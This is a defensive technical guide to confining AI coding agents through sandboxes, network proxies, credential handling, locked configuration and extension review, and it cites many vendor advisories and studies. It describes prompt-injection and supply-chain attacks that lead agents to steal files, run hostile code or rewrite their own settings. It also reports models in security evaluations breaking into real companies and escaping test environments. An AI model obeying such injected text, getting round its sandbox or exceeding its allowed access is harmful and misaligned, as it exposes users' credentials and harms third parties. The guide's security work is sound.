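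Even the strongest boundary restricts only the programs inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tools for reading and editing files follow the harness's permission rules instead, and hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. To confine them all, the user has to run the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

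### Files

A file policy sorts paths into those a command can change, those it can only read and those it cannot see. Write access needs tight limits because a command that can edit a shell's start-up file, or replace a program the user often runs, can get its code executed outside the sandbox later. Coding agents therefore usually let commands write only in the project folder and a temporary folder. Some paths within those folders must still be read-only, including the agent's own settings.

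Read access gets less attention than write access, although a stolen key can do more harm than a damaged file. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. Users can block reads of individual paths, or turn on a setting that blocks reads of their home folder and other places that hold personal files while keeping the project readable.

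Codex has a more uniform system, still in beta in July 2026. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that mark each path as "read", "write" or "deny". A rule for a narrower path overrides a rule for a broader one, and "deny" takes precedence if two rules name the same path. A profile can let the agent edit a project while hiding all files with names ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords.

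Path rules can fail when a permitted folder contains a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, because the link may lead outside the folder. The harness has to follow the link before it checks the path. Rules can also miss files that did not exist when the session began. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime builds its built-in list of protected paths only at launch, so it does not protect a repository that the agent downloads later.

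Files written inside a sandbox can also endanger programs outside it that trust them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes this problem in several coding agents. The remedy is to get the user's approval before the agent creates or changes a file that can start a program, and to run the programs that read such files under the same restrictions as the agent. Anthropic also advises that, after an unattended session, users review every path they left writable.

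### Network access

A safe network policy blocks every connection by default and allows only the few that the task needs. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network environment with no direct connection to the outside. The command can reach only a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and forwards network traffic. When a command requests a website, the proxy checks the site's name against a list of allowed domains. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks all connections except those to the proxy.

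This arrangement also stops `ping`, which could leak data from earlier versions of Claude Code, because the proxy does not carry that kind of traffic. However, most database clients ignore the proxy, so honest users cannot connect with them even to an allowed address.

Attackers can still steal data through an allowed domain. Anyone can open an account on a large site such as github.com, so a command with access to the site can upload stolen files to the attacker's account. After an outside report, Anthropic found the same weakness in its own product, Claude Cowork, which had to reach `api.anthropic.com` to function. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination,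 which was on the allowlist.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that inspects requests to Anthropic's API and accepts only those carrying the session's own token. The company now regards allowing a domain as granting access to every function available there. This view is correct, and it means that a short list of allowed domains is much safer, if less convenient. Wang and Zheng reach a similar conclusion and recommend rules that also cover the type of request and the part of the site, so that a command could, for example, download from a site but not upload to it.

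Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt it to enforce rules this detailed, and every program in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate. Without decryption, the proxy can read only the name of the site. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. It relies on the site name that the command gives, which makes domain fronting possible, in which a program openly names an allowed site but requests a different one inside the encrypted connection.

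The attacker may also target the local machine, since a domain name can resolve to a local address, such as the one where many cloud servers obtain their credentials. Claude Code and Codex refuse such names, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that a hostile name server might still get past Codex's check by changing its answer afterwards. *Sandlock* looks up each permitted name once, at the start of the run, and uses that address throughout.

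Local programs also accept requests through sockets, which are connection points on the same machine. A command that can use Docker's socket can make Docker start a container with access to the host's files, so it can reach those files without escaping the sandbox. The sandbox should block these sockets unless the task requires one.

### Credentials

Any command that can read a credential in a file or an environment variable (a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts) can copy it. A short-lived token soon expires, which limits how long a thief can use it. A narrow token permits only certain actions, such as commenting on one repository. Commands in the sandbox can't copy a credential that is kept outside it.

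An operator can keep a secret outside the sandbox by giving the command a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real credential in outgoing requests. Cloudflare offers this for its hosted sandboxes, and Claude Code can do it on a user's own computer. Claude Code's version requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a feature that Anthropic still calls experimental. The user can name the sites that may receive the real credential. If they name none, the proxy sends it to every allowed domain that the command contacts with the placeholder, so an attacker with an account on one of those sites might be able to read it there.

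A proxy that holds the real token can stop a hostile command from copying it, but the command can still make requests that the proxy will sign. The proxy therefore has to check what each request does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that handles all version-control traffic for Claude Code's cloud sessions. It gives the sandbox a limited credential, confirms that the agent is uploading only to the configured branch (a separate line of changes), and then attaches the real token. A hijacked agent could still upload malicious code to that branch, where a reviewer might catch it.

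Short token lifetimes have a similar weakness, since any command that runs during a token's one-hour lifetime can use all of its permissions. Claude Cowork keeps the user's own credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for the session. An administrator can cancel this token without affecting the user's other logins.

In Codex's cloud service, a set-up phase can use the network and any secrets to install what the project needs. The service then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This works well if the set-up phase runs only trusted code, but if it installs packages chosen by an outsider, their installation scripts run while the secrets are still available.

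### What Claude Code and Codex confine by default

The two agents differ in how they are confined by default on a user's own computer. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's from June and July 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user or an administrator turns it on | On |
| Files that commands can change | With the sandbox on, the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project folder and temporary folders |
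| Network | With the sandbox on, no domain allowed at first, and a request for approval when a command needs a new one | Off |
| Hiding credentials from commands | Only the files and variables that the user lists | "Deny" rules for files, in a beta feature |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |

Neither set of defaults is complete. A Codex user who turns on network access gets unrestricted outbound connections unless they also turn on a proxy with domain rules. OpenAI's managed policy for its own staff's agents permits connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

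Claude Code can run commands outside its sandbox in three other cases. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to exit instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to retry it outside, and if an existing rule permits the command, the retry runs without asking the user. Docker does not work in the sandbox, so users who need it often exempt it, and an exempt command runs with the user's full access. Administrators can require the sandbox, make Claude Code exit when the sandbox cannot start, and forbid retries outside it. A company that relies on the sandbox should do all three.

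Sandboxed agents interrupt their users less often. Anthropic reported that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, and repeated the figure in May 2026. In February 2026, Betts and colleagues reported that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These are vendors' figures for their own products, and they measure interruptions, not attacks prevented. The 84% figure also depends on letting commands run without approval inside the sandbox's boundary, so a badly configured boundary would reduce prompts just as much.

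Many users still run coding agents without a sandbox. Cursor said that a third of requests on supported platforms ran in its sandbox. Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people and found that fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The sample is too small to generalise from and was recruited largely through his own contacts, but leaving sandboxes off by default is unlikely to encourage their use.

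### When the isolation was missing

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, where they had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online.

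Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three cases on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the PyPI registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials stolen from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

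Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. Neither firm knew of the open connection until July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its records. That month, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believed none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

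Everyone involved had assumed the environment was isolated, and the prompt stated this as fact. That probably made matters worse by encouraging the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to keep API keys outside the environment, and to tell the model that it must not use the internet, not that there is no internet access.

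A team with an ordinary coding agent can check its sandbox in a few minutes by having the agent try to write a file in the home folder, read a dummy credential and connect to a site that is not on the allowlist. All three attempts should fail. A permitted action should succeed, since otherwise a broken tool could look like a working restriction. The agent has to run these commands itself, because commands that a user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. The team should repeat the check whenever the harness, the operating system or the settings change, as a missing component can leave Claude Code running without its sandbox.

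Such a check finds access that was left open, but not unknown vulnerabilities. In the case OpenAI disclosed, models escaped a properly closed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and ends the task if it detects one.

### Confining the review agent

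Suppose the example project's review agent runs contributors' tests in a job without a sandbox. The job's environment variables hold a token that can comment on and merge changes, and a key for the model provider's API. The maintainers add one limit at a time.

| Limits in place | Files within reach | Network within reach | Use of credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything the runner's user can read or change, including the harness | Any address | Can copy both secrets and merge a malicious change |
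| Files | Can read the project and the test tools, and change only a temporary copy of the project | Any address | Can still copy both secrets and merge |
| Files and network | Unchanged | The hosting site and the model provider | Can still merge, or publish both secrets in a comment |
| Files, network and credentials | Unchanged | The same two sites, through a proxy that allows only model requests and one review of this pull request | Cannot copy either secret or merge, but can post a false review and use up the model budget |
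| The same, with the harness outside the sandbox and only commands inside | Unchanged | None | None |

File limits alone achieve little here because the secrets are not in files. Removing the agent's permission to merge helps most, and the agent does not need that permission to write a review. In the final arrangement, the harness contacts the model and posts the review, so the tests need no network connection. The harness must not load settings from the pull request, or the outsider could run code outside the sandbox before the first test.

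If the tests need packages from the internet, the maintainers can install them beforehand from the list in the project's main branch, with no secrets present. If a pull request adds a new package, a person should review it before anything installs it.

A hostile test can still print false results or text designed to mislead the model, so a maintainer must approve every merge. The test could also attack the kernel, so a virtual machine is the better choice. It adds a fraction of a second at start-up, which is negligible compared with the length of a test run. Deleting the machine after each review removes anything the outsider's code left inside it.

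## Protecting the agent's settings and instruction files

A sandbox confines only the programs that the harness starts inside it, and the harness's configuration determines which programs it starts and where. An attacker who can write to that configuration may not need to escape the sandbox, because the harness will start the attacker's program outside it or leave the sandbox off.

### Why a settings file can act as code

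An agent's settings can name hooks and tool servers, which the harness starts as programs, and can approve commands in advance. In most other programs, a settings file holds passive choices such as a colour theme or a default folder. An agent's settings can also set an environment variable that changes where the harness sends its requests to the model. Whoever controls the new address receives the user's API key and can answer in the model's place. The security company Check Point, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), concludes that "configuration files effectively become part of the execution layer".

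Coding agents usually combine settings from the project folder, the user's home folder and, in some companies, a file that only an administrator can change. Project settings give everyone who downloads the project the same code formatter and tool servers, but they also let the project's author choose commands that run on other people's computers.

An attacker can supply a repository that already contains hostile settings, or get an agent to write them into a project its user trusts. Asking the user whether to trust a folder may stop the first attack, but it does not protect against settings the agent changes after the user has agreed.

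### Repositories that arrive with hostile settings

Claude Code keeps its project settings in a file inside the repository, so anyone who can commit to the repository can change them. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the researchers found there for Check Point. The first involved a hook that ran at the start of a session. Claude Code's prompt to trust the folder suggested that it would request permission before executing anything, but the hook ran as soon as the researchers accepted. Anthropic's fix, completed on 26 August 2025, was a clearer warning, so it works only if the user reads the warning and refuses.

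The next flaw, recorded as CVE-2025-59536 in the public catalogue of software flaws, did not require the user to accept anything. A repository can list tool servers, and Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before starting them. However, another project setting approved every listed server in advance, and Claude Code applied it even when it came from the repository. The server's command ran while the trust question was still on the screen. Since 22 September 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user's approval regardless of that setting.

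CVE-2026-21852 let an attacker steal a user's API key through a project that redirected Claude Code's requests to another server. Claude Code sent its first requests, with the key attached, before the user had said whether to trust the folder. The attacker could then use the key to reach files that colleagues had stored in the same online workspace. Anthropic's service refused to return files that users had uploaded, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to copy a file and then downloading the copy. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 28 December 2025 by blocking all requests until the user accepts the folder. A user who accepts a hostile folder may still send the key to the wrong server.

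Codex had a similar weakness. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), versions up to 0.23.0 loaded a project's settings and environment file without asking the user, and immediately ran the commands in its tool-server definitions.

The same thing happened with Amazon Q Developer in 2026. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes how the assistant, as soon as the developer activated it, started the tool servers listed in the project folder. Each server inherited the developer's whole environment, which often includes cloud credentials. In Wiz's test, the planted command used the developer's active cloud session and sent the session's identity to an outside server.

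AWS and Wiz disagree about what the user had to accept before the attack could work. AWS's official advisory, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), states that the attack works only if the user trusts the workspace when prompted. Wiz reported that users saw no dialog about the servers and that no trust check stopped the servers from running in an untrusted folder. The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes between trusting a folder and approving a server, which reconciles most of the two accounts. A developer who trusts a folder to edit its code has not knowingly agreed to start a program with their cloud credentials. But if Wiz is also right about the missing trust check, refusing to trust the folder would not have prevented the attack.

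Amazon Q now warns about an untrusted server and lets the developer inspect and reject the command. Amazon released this fix on 12 May 2026 in version 1.65.0 of the language server, the component that all the Amazon Q editor plugins share. AWS recommends version 1.69.0, which also fixes CVE-2026-12958, a failure to check symbolic links that lead out of the trusted workspace. The language server normally updates itself when the user reloads the editor, unless the company's network blocks the update. Wiz mentions no change to the inherited environment, so a developer who approves a server should assume that it can read every credential in that environment.

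### Commands in a repository's Git configuration

An attacker can also target an agent through a project that contains no agent settings. Git, the version-control program that most developers use, keeps a local configuration file in a hidden folder inside each copy of a repository. Some settings in this file name programs for Git to run. For example, `core.fsmonitor` names a helper program that reports which files have changed, and Git runs it during routine operations such as checking a project's status.

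Harnesses run such operations in the background to check which branch the user is on and what has changed. In September 2026 the security company Manifold reported eight flaws of this kind across seven agents. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker's program ran with the user's full rights, outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt.

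The attack does not work through an ordinary clone, Git's normal way of downloading a repository, because cloning does not copy the local configuration file. The victim has to receive the whole folder another way, such as in a zip archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick. An attacker therefore cannot spread the attack through a popular public repository, but a client or supposed employer could still send a folder that contains it.

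| Agent | Versions known to be vulnerable | Status in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| goose | All before 1.44.0 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex command-line tool | 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Codex desktop app | Several, on macOS and Windows | Fixed in 26.519.22136 (macOS) and 26.519.21041 (Windows) |
| Claude Code, at start-up | 2.1.193 | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, in a review command | 2.1.252 | Still vulnerable on 1 September |
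| Cursor | No version given | Fixed |
| Hermes Agent | 0.18.2 to 0.21.0 | Fixed in the source code on 2 September |
| Qwen Code | 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 | Still vulnerable on 1 September |
| Grok Build | 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 | Still vulnerable on 1 September |

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), goose ran the attacker's command before contacting a model or receiving a prompt from the user. This happened when the user started goose's code-review command, so a developer could trigger the attack by asking goose to check a suspicious project.

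Manifold advises agent makers to neutralise the Git configuration on every background call, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. Its example switches off `core.fsmonitor`, but disabling that setting alone would leave other routes open. OpenAI published three CVE records for Codex on 1 September, each about a different group of settings. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers the file-change helper, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers filters, which are programs that convert files as Git reads or stores them, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) covers the folder where Git looks for its own hooks.

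The Hermes repair is the most thorough of those with published details. OSV's *CVE-2026-71963* (2026) confirms the corrected source code, and HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* describes what it does. The harness now runs Git in a separate environment that overrides the file-change helper, hooks, credential helpers, pagers and editors. It also adds two options to commands that compare files, because either option alone leaves another kind of helper active. The developers tested ten automatic routes with the real Git program, and the change blocked all ten. But when HOL published its account, no numbered release contained the repair, so users on the latest release were still vulnerable.

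A fix can also disappear in a later version. The Hacker News reports that in version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from checking Git's status before the trust question. Manifold found the same start-up behaviour in version 2.1.193, from June 2026. Visual Studio Code (CVE-2021-43891) and JetBrains' editors (CVE-2022-24346) had the same flaw before agents existed. An automated test that opens a malicious repository before each release would catch the flaw if it returned.

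The severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws to repair first. All three Codex flaws require the user to open a folder that the attacker has prepared. Yet the filter flaw scores 9.8 out of 10, which normally describes an attack that needs no action by the victim, while the other two score 7.3.

Users can avoid the problem by cloning a fresh copy from a source they trust. If they have only an archive, they can delete the hidden `.git` folder before opening the project. This removes the hostile Git configuration and the project's history, but not any hostile agent settings stored among the project's own files.

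### Agents that rewrite their own settings

A project's settings can become hostile even after a user has checked the project and had good reason to trust it. For example, the agent may read a web page or an issue containing injected text that leads it to edit a configuration file. The harness or the code editor later runs what the file specifies. A harness that asks before each shell command may let the agent edit project files freely, because editing files is the agent's job, so the agent can cause a command to run without requesting it.

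In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, the result of six months' work on AI code editors. The Hacker News (2025) reports that he disclosed more than 30 flaws, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The attacks combined prompt injection with the editors' legitimate features to steal data or run code.

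Editors had such features long before they had agents. For example, a setting may name the program that checks code in a given language, and the editor runs that program when someone opens a file. This was reasonable while only the user edited the settings, but it became dangerous once an agent could edit them too. Marzouk said he was most surprised that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". The number of flaws shows how common the design is, but it does not measure how often a given model would follow the injected text. Because the products have different makers, no single update repairs them all.

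Kiro, AWS's agent-based code editor, has been vulnerable to both kinds of attack. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) reports that, before version 0.8.0, opening a project folder from a hostile repository could run the attacker's code. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that the agent could change its own surroundings, because Kiro's file-writing tool could alter files that the editor executes automatically, such as the list of tasks to run when a folder opens. An outsider's instructions could make the agent write a command there, and the editor would run it when the user next opened the folder.

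AWS fixed this in version 0.11 and offers no workaround for older versions. GCVE (2026), which reproduces the official record, credits the security company Cymulate with the discovery and gives severity scores of 8.8 and 8.6 under two versions of the scoring system. CISA listed no known exploitation, but it made that entry on the day of publication, so the entry is little evidence about the months that followed.

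A harness can refuse to write to sensitive paths or require the user's approval first. The list of sensitive paths must then include every file that some program might execute, and any new editor extension may add another. Chen and Lin measured the same weakness in lists of forbidden commands. The rule must also cover writes made through shell commands and symbolic links. SymJack, an attack published in May 2026, uses symbolic links to mislead coding agents about which file they are changing.

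### Instruction files and memory

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md does not execute code itself. Its instructions have an effect only if the model follows them, and the sandbox and permission rules still apply to any action the model takes as a result.

These files should have more protection than ordinary project documents because the harness presents them as guidance from the operator and reloads them every session. With one added line, an attacker could tell the agent to skip a certain test or to show passwords in full when it reviews a configuration. Filters that look for instructions hidden in data are little help here because the whole file is supposed to be instructions.

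Skills are folders of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces their worst risks to the format itself, which does not separate instructions from data and lets a user's single approval stay in force. Similarly, if a user trusted a folder months ago, that trust still covers an instruction file in it that a colleague's update has since changed.

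Some agents also write memory files, which are notes that they load in later sessions. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, June 2026) tests how easily such notes and an agent's settings can be used against the user. It covers OpenClaw and two systems derived from it, NemoClaw and SeClaw. All three run continuously on the user's computer with access to files, credentials and outside services. NemoClaw runs its central program and its tools under separate user accounts. SeClaw adds a sandbox, audits of skills and memory, and several other defences, but supports fewer features.

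The researchers ran each of 406 tasks in a fresh container that held the real agent software and marked, fake credentials. Of these tasks, 60 concerned persistent state, meaning memory and settings that survive a restart:

- In 20 tasks, the user asked the agent to process a document or email containing hidden directives, which the agent might save to its memory.
- In 10 tasks, a skill or an earlier act of tampering had changed the memory file directly.
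- In 20 tasks, ordinary work such as debugging led the agent to save passwords in its notes.
- In 10 tasks, a skill changed the agent's configuration, for example to run commands without asking, to remove a login requirement or to schedule a job that kept copying the user's files elsewhere.

The scoring software checked whether the planted material survived and whether it influenced the agent's later behaviour. The table shows the share of the 60 tasks in which the attack succeeded.

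| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |
| Average | 55.7% | 53.3% | 45.3% |

The model mattered more than the platform. On OpenClaw, the attack success rate ranged from 10.0% to 78.3% across models, with the same software and tasks. SeClaw's defences helped both GPT models a great deal, but successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 6 on OpenClaw to 19 on SeClaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse on SeClaw. Niu and colleagues attribute this to SeClaw's structured tool calls, whose required fields the model filled with real credentials that it had previously concealed. The result for Gemini 3 Flash changed by only one task, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

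These figures cover more than tampering. In a third of the tasks, nobody attacked the agent, but it stored passwords that it should have left out. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing set-ups than for estimating how often an outsider would succeed.

Six of the ten configuration tasks could not work on SeClaw because the settings they tried to change do not exist there. Removing a dangerous setting completely prevents tampering with it, but users lose the flexibility it offered. None of the three platforms locked its configuration against changes by the agent, so the study did not test how well a lock would work. SeClaw's memory protection, which combines an audit with the ability to restore earlier versions, lowered the average attack rate by only about one percentage point on the memory tasks.

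### Comparing the controls

No single control fully covers both attacks.

| Control | Repository with hostile settings | Agent that rewrites its own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before a folder is trusted | Stops them if the user refuses and nothing runs before the answer | Misses it, since the user already trusts the folder |
| Settings that only an administrator can write | Stop whatever the administrator's rules forbid | Protect the administrator's file, but not the project's or the user's |
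| Read-only mounts | Miss them, since the harness can still read the hostile file | Stop writes by every program that sees only the read-only copy |
| Hashes checked at start | Stop any file that nobody has approved | Catch the change at the next start |
| Code-owner review | Stops hostile changes to the team's own project, but not other people's repositories | Misses it, unless the agent submits the change for review |

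A trust question works only if the harness does nothing with the project until the user answers, not even run Git commands or make network requests. The harness should show the exact commands the project would run, as Amazon Q now does for tool servers. It should also store the answer with a hash of the settings and ask again if those settings change. Even then, the question comes at a bad time, because the user has just opened the project and wants to start work.

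The operating system protects administrator-only settings by preventing an ordinary user's programs from changing the file. This protection is lost if the agent runs with full rights over the machine, as it may in a carelessly built container. It also depends on how the harness combines settings from different places. If the harness runs project hooks in addition to the administrator's, a hostile project hook still runs, so the administrator's file has to forbid project hooks explicitly. The same file should keep the sandbox on, set a fixed address for model requests and list the permitted tool servers. These settings don't affect Git, which reads its own configuration.

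A read-only mount lets processes inside a container or sandbox read the configuration but blocks all changes. It should cover whole folders, because an agent that cannot edit a settings file may be able to create a second one that the harness also reads. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover the file-editing tools, so the whole harness has to run inside the container. The harness then cannot save a user's "always allow" decisions in the protected folder, which is an advantage for an unattended job.

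A small program runs before the harness, computes the hash of each configuration file and compares it with an approved list. The agent must not be able to write to the list or the program. If a hook runs a script, someone can change the script without changing the settings file, so the list has to include every script that a setting names. Hash checks suit a server whose settings change once a month. On a developer's laptop, where settings change often, people would soon approve every alarm. Hash checks suit memory files even less, because the agent changes those files as part of its work and comparing hashes doesn't show whether a new note is useful or planted.

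Code-hosting sites let a project name code owners, who must approve changes to certain files. Donenfeld and Vanunu advise reviewing configuration changes as strictly as source code, and a code-owner rule enforces this. The file that lists the owners needs an owner too, or an attacker could first remove the rule. Git's local configuration never goes through review, because Git does not include it in the changes people submit.

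A developer who often opens strangers' projects benefits most from the trust question, plus a container around the whole harness in case something runs before they answer it. A company that manages its employees' computers should start with administrator-only settings, because they don't depend on each employee's judgement. Read-only mounts are the easiest protection for automated jobs, which rarely have a good reason to change their own configuration.

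### Sorting the example project's configuration files

Suppose the example project's maintainers also use a coding agent on their laptops. The repository contains a settings file with a hook that formats code after every edit, a list of tool servers, an AGENTS.md file and a list of tasks for the code editor. The maintainers sort these and the related files by when they take effect, earliest first.

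| File | Who can write it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local Git configuration | Whoever prepared the copy, and any unconfined command in the project folder | At any Git command, possibly before the trust question |
| Editor's task list | Anyone whose change gets merged, and the agent | When the folder opens in the editor |
| Administrator's settings | The administrator | At the start of every session |
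| Personal settings in the home folder | The maintainer, and any unconfined command | At the start of every session, in all projects |
| Project settings and tool-server list | Anyone whose change gets merged, and the agent | At the start of a session, once the user trusts the folder |
| AGENTS.md | Anyone whose change gets merged, and the agent | When the model reads its first prompt |
| Formatting script that the hook runs | Anyone whose change gets merged, and the agent | After the agent's next edit |

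Outsiders can propose changes to the files in four of these rows by opening a pull request. The maintainers make themselves code owners of those files and of the list of owners, and they require the approval to come from a person. Otherwise an outsider could get a new hook approved by misleading the review agent.

The formatting script is the easiest to overlook. An outsider might submit a pull request that corrects a few spelling mistakes and adds one line to the script. The settings file would not change, so a rule or hash that covered only that file would not flag the change. After the merge, the new line would run on each maintainer's laptop as soon as their agent edited a file.

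Code ownership does not protect files that never pass through a pull request. The maintainers can keep the local Git configuration clean by making a fresh clone of the project and never opening a copy that someone has sent them. They protect their personal settings by running the agent in a container that does not include their home folder. Otherwise, a single hostile command on a laptop could add a hook to every project the maintainer opens, as some malware already does.

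The harness needs none of the project's settings on the runners. The maintainers put the harness's configuration in the machine's disk image, mount it read-only and tell the harness to ignore settings in the repository. They apply the same rule to AGENTS.md, because a review job that loaded the file from an unmerged pull request would follow instructions from the person whose work it was reviewing. The maintainers change a runner's settings by building a new image, which takes a few minutes longer than editing a file but records who changed what.

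## Checking extensions before installation and after updates

A locked settings file controls which extensions the harness starts, but not what they contain. The publisher of an approved extension can usually replace its code or instructions later, and the harness will run the new version under the old approval.

Many extensions come from large collections with little oversight. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an index of more than 177,000 MCP tools. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a marketplace with more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers filled OpenClaw's marketplace with skills that stole cloud credentials, according to *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

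### When the malicious part arrives and how it acts

Kan and colleagues classify malicious extensions by whether the malicious part is present at installation or arrives in an update, and by whether it acts through the extension's own code or through text that the model reads.

| | Acts through the extension's own code | Acts through text that the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Present at installation | A tool server that copies private files whenever the agent uses it | A skill whose instructions lead the model to write and run harmful code |
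| Added by an update | A harmless tool server whose new version starts copying private files | A harmless tool server whose new description tells the model to make an extra, harmful tool call |

A review before installation can find only what is already in the extension, so patient attackers start with a harmless version. Kan and colleagues give two examples from ordinary software. A maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library for Linux, spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor. Another attacker became the maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, and then added code that stole cryptocurrency.

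Control of an extension can also pass to someone else without its users noticing. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* mentions the takeover of the repositories behind 925 skills, which affected 134,000 agents. AIR Security sells protection against such attacks and is the only source for those figures.

### Skills that mislead the model

Qu and colleagues hid malicious code in the examples and configuration templates of skills' documentation, without including any instructions to do harm. A model processing a file looks for an example, copies its code and may then run it. The researchers started with 81 skills written by experts and used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce variants, bringing the total to 1,070. They tested every skill on eight combinations of harness and model by asking the agent to process a file with the skill.

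| Harness and model | Ran the malicious code | Wrote it but did not run it | Stopped with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 1.5% | 64.5% |
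| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 7.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 9.8% | 6.5% |

In the remaining tests, the agent or its harness refused. The study's headline range of 11.6% to 33.5% includes tests where agents wrote malicious code but didn't run it. Agents ran the code in 2.3% to 27.1% of tests. Two combinations of harness and model had so many technical failures that their rates are probably too low. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 ran the malicious code in about 72% of the tests that had no technical errors.

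For comparison, the researchers also gave Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 skills that openly ordered the model to run something harmful, and none worked. They conclude that a well-trained model makes the harness's own defences almost redundant. But those defences still seem to matter, since Sonnet 4.6 ran 25 malicious skills in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands, which relied on the model alone.

The most successful skills looked like routine set-up work. Of the 25 that Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code, 18 changed the settings of a package installer or a similar tool. The only skill whose code all three models ran in Claude Code added the attacker's server to the sources Python's package installer searches, so the attacker could supply malicious packages later. Codex's sandbox did not prevent such changes, because the altered files were in the project folder, where the agent was allowed to write.

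SkillScan, a scanner that searches skills for known patterns of malicious code, caught 90.7% of the 1,070 skills. It missed 99, and 27 of those also got past the models' own safeguards. Qu and colleagues reported four flaws that the vendors confirmed, two of which had fixes by publication. After OpenHands added a warning to its prompt that repository content is untrusted, the agent refused all three attacks that had previously worked. This result is encouraging, but three cases are far too few to rely on.

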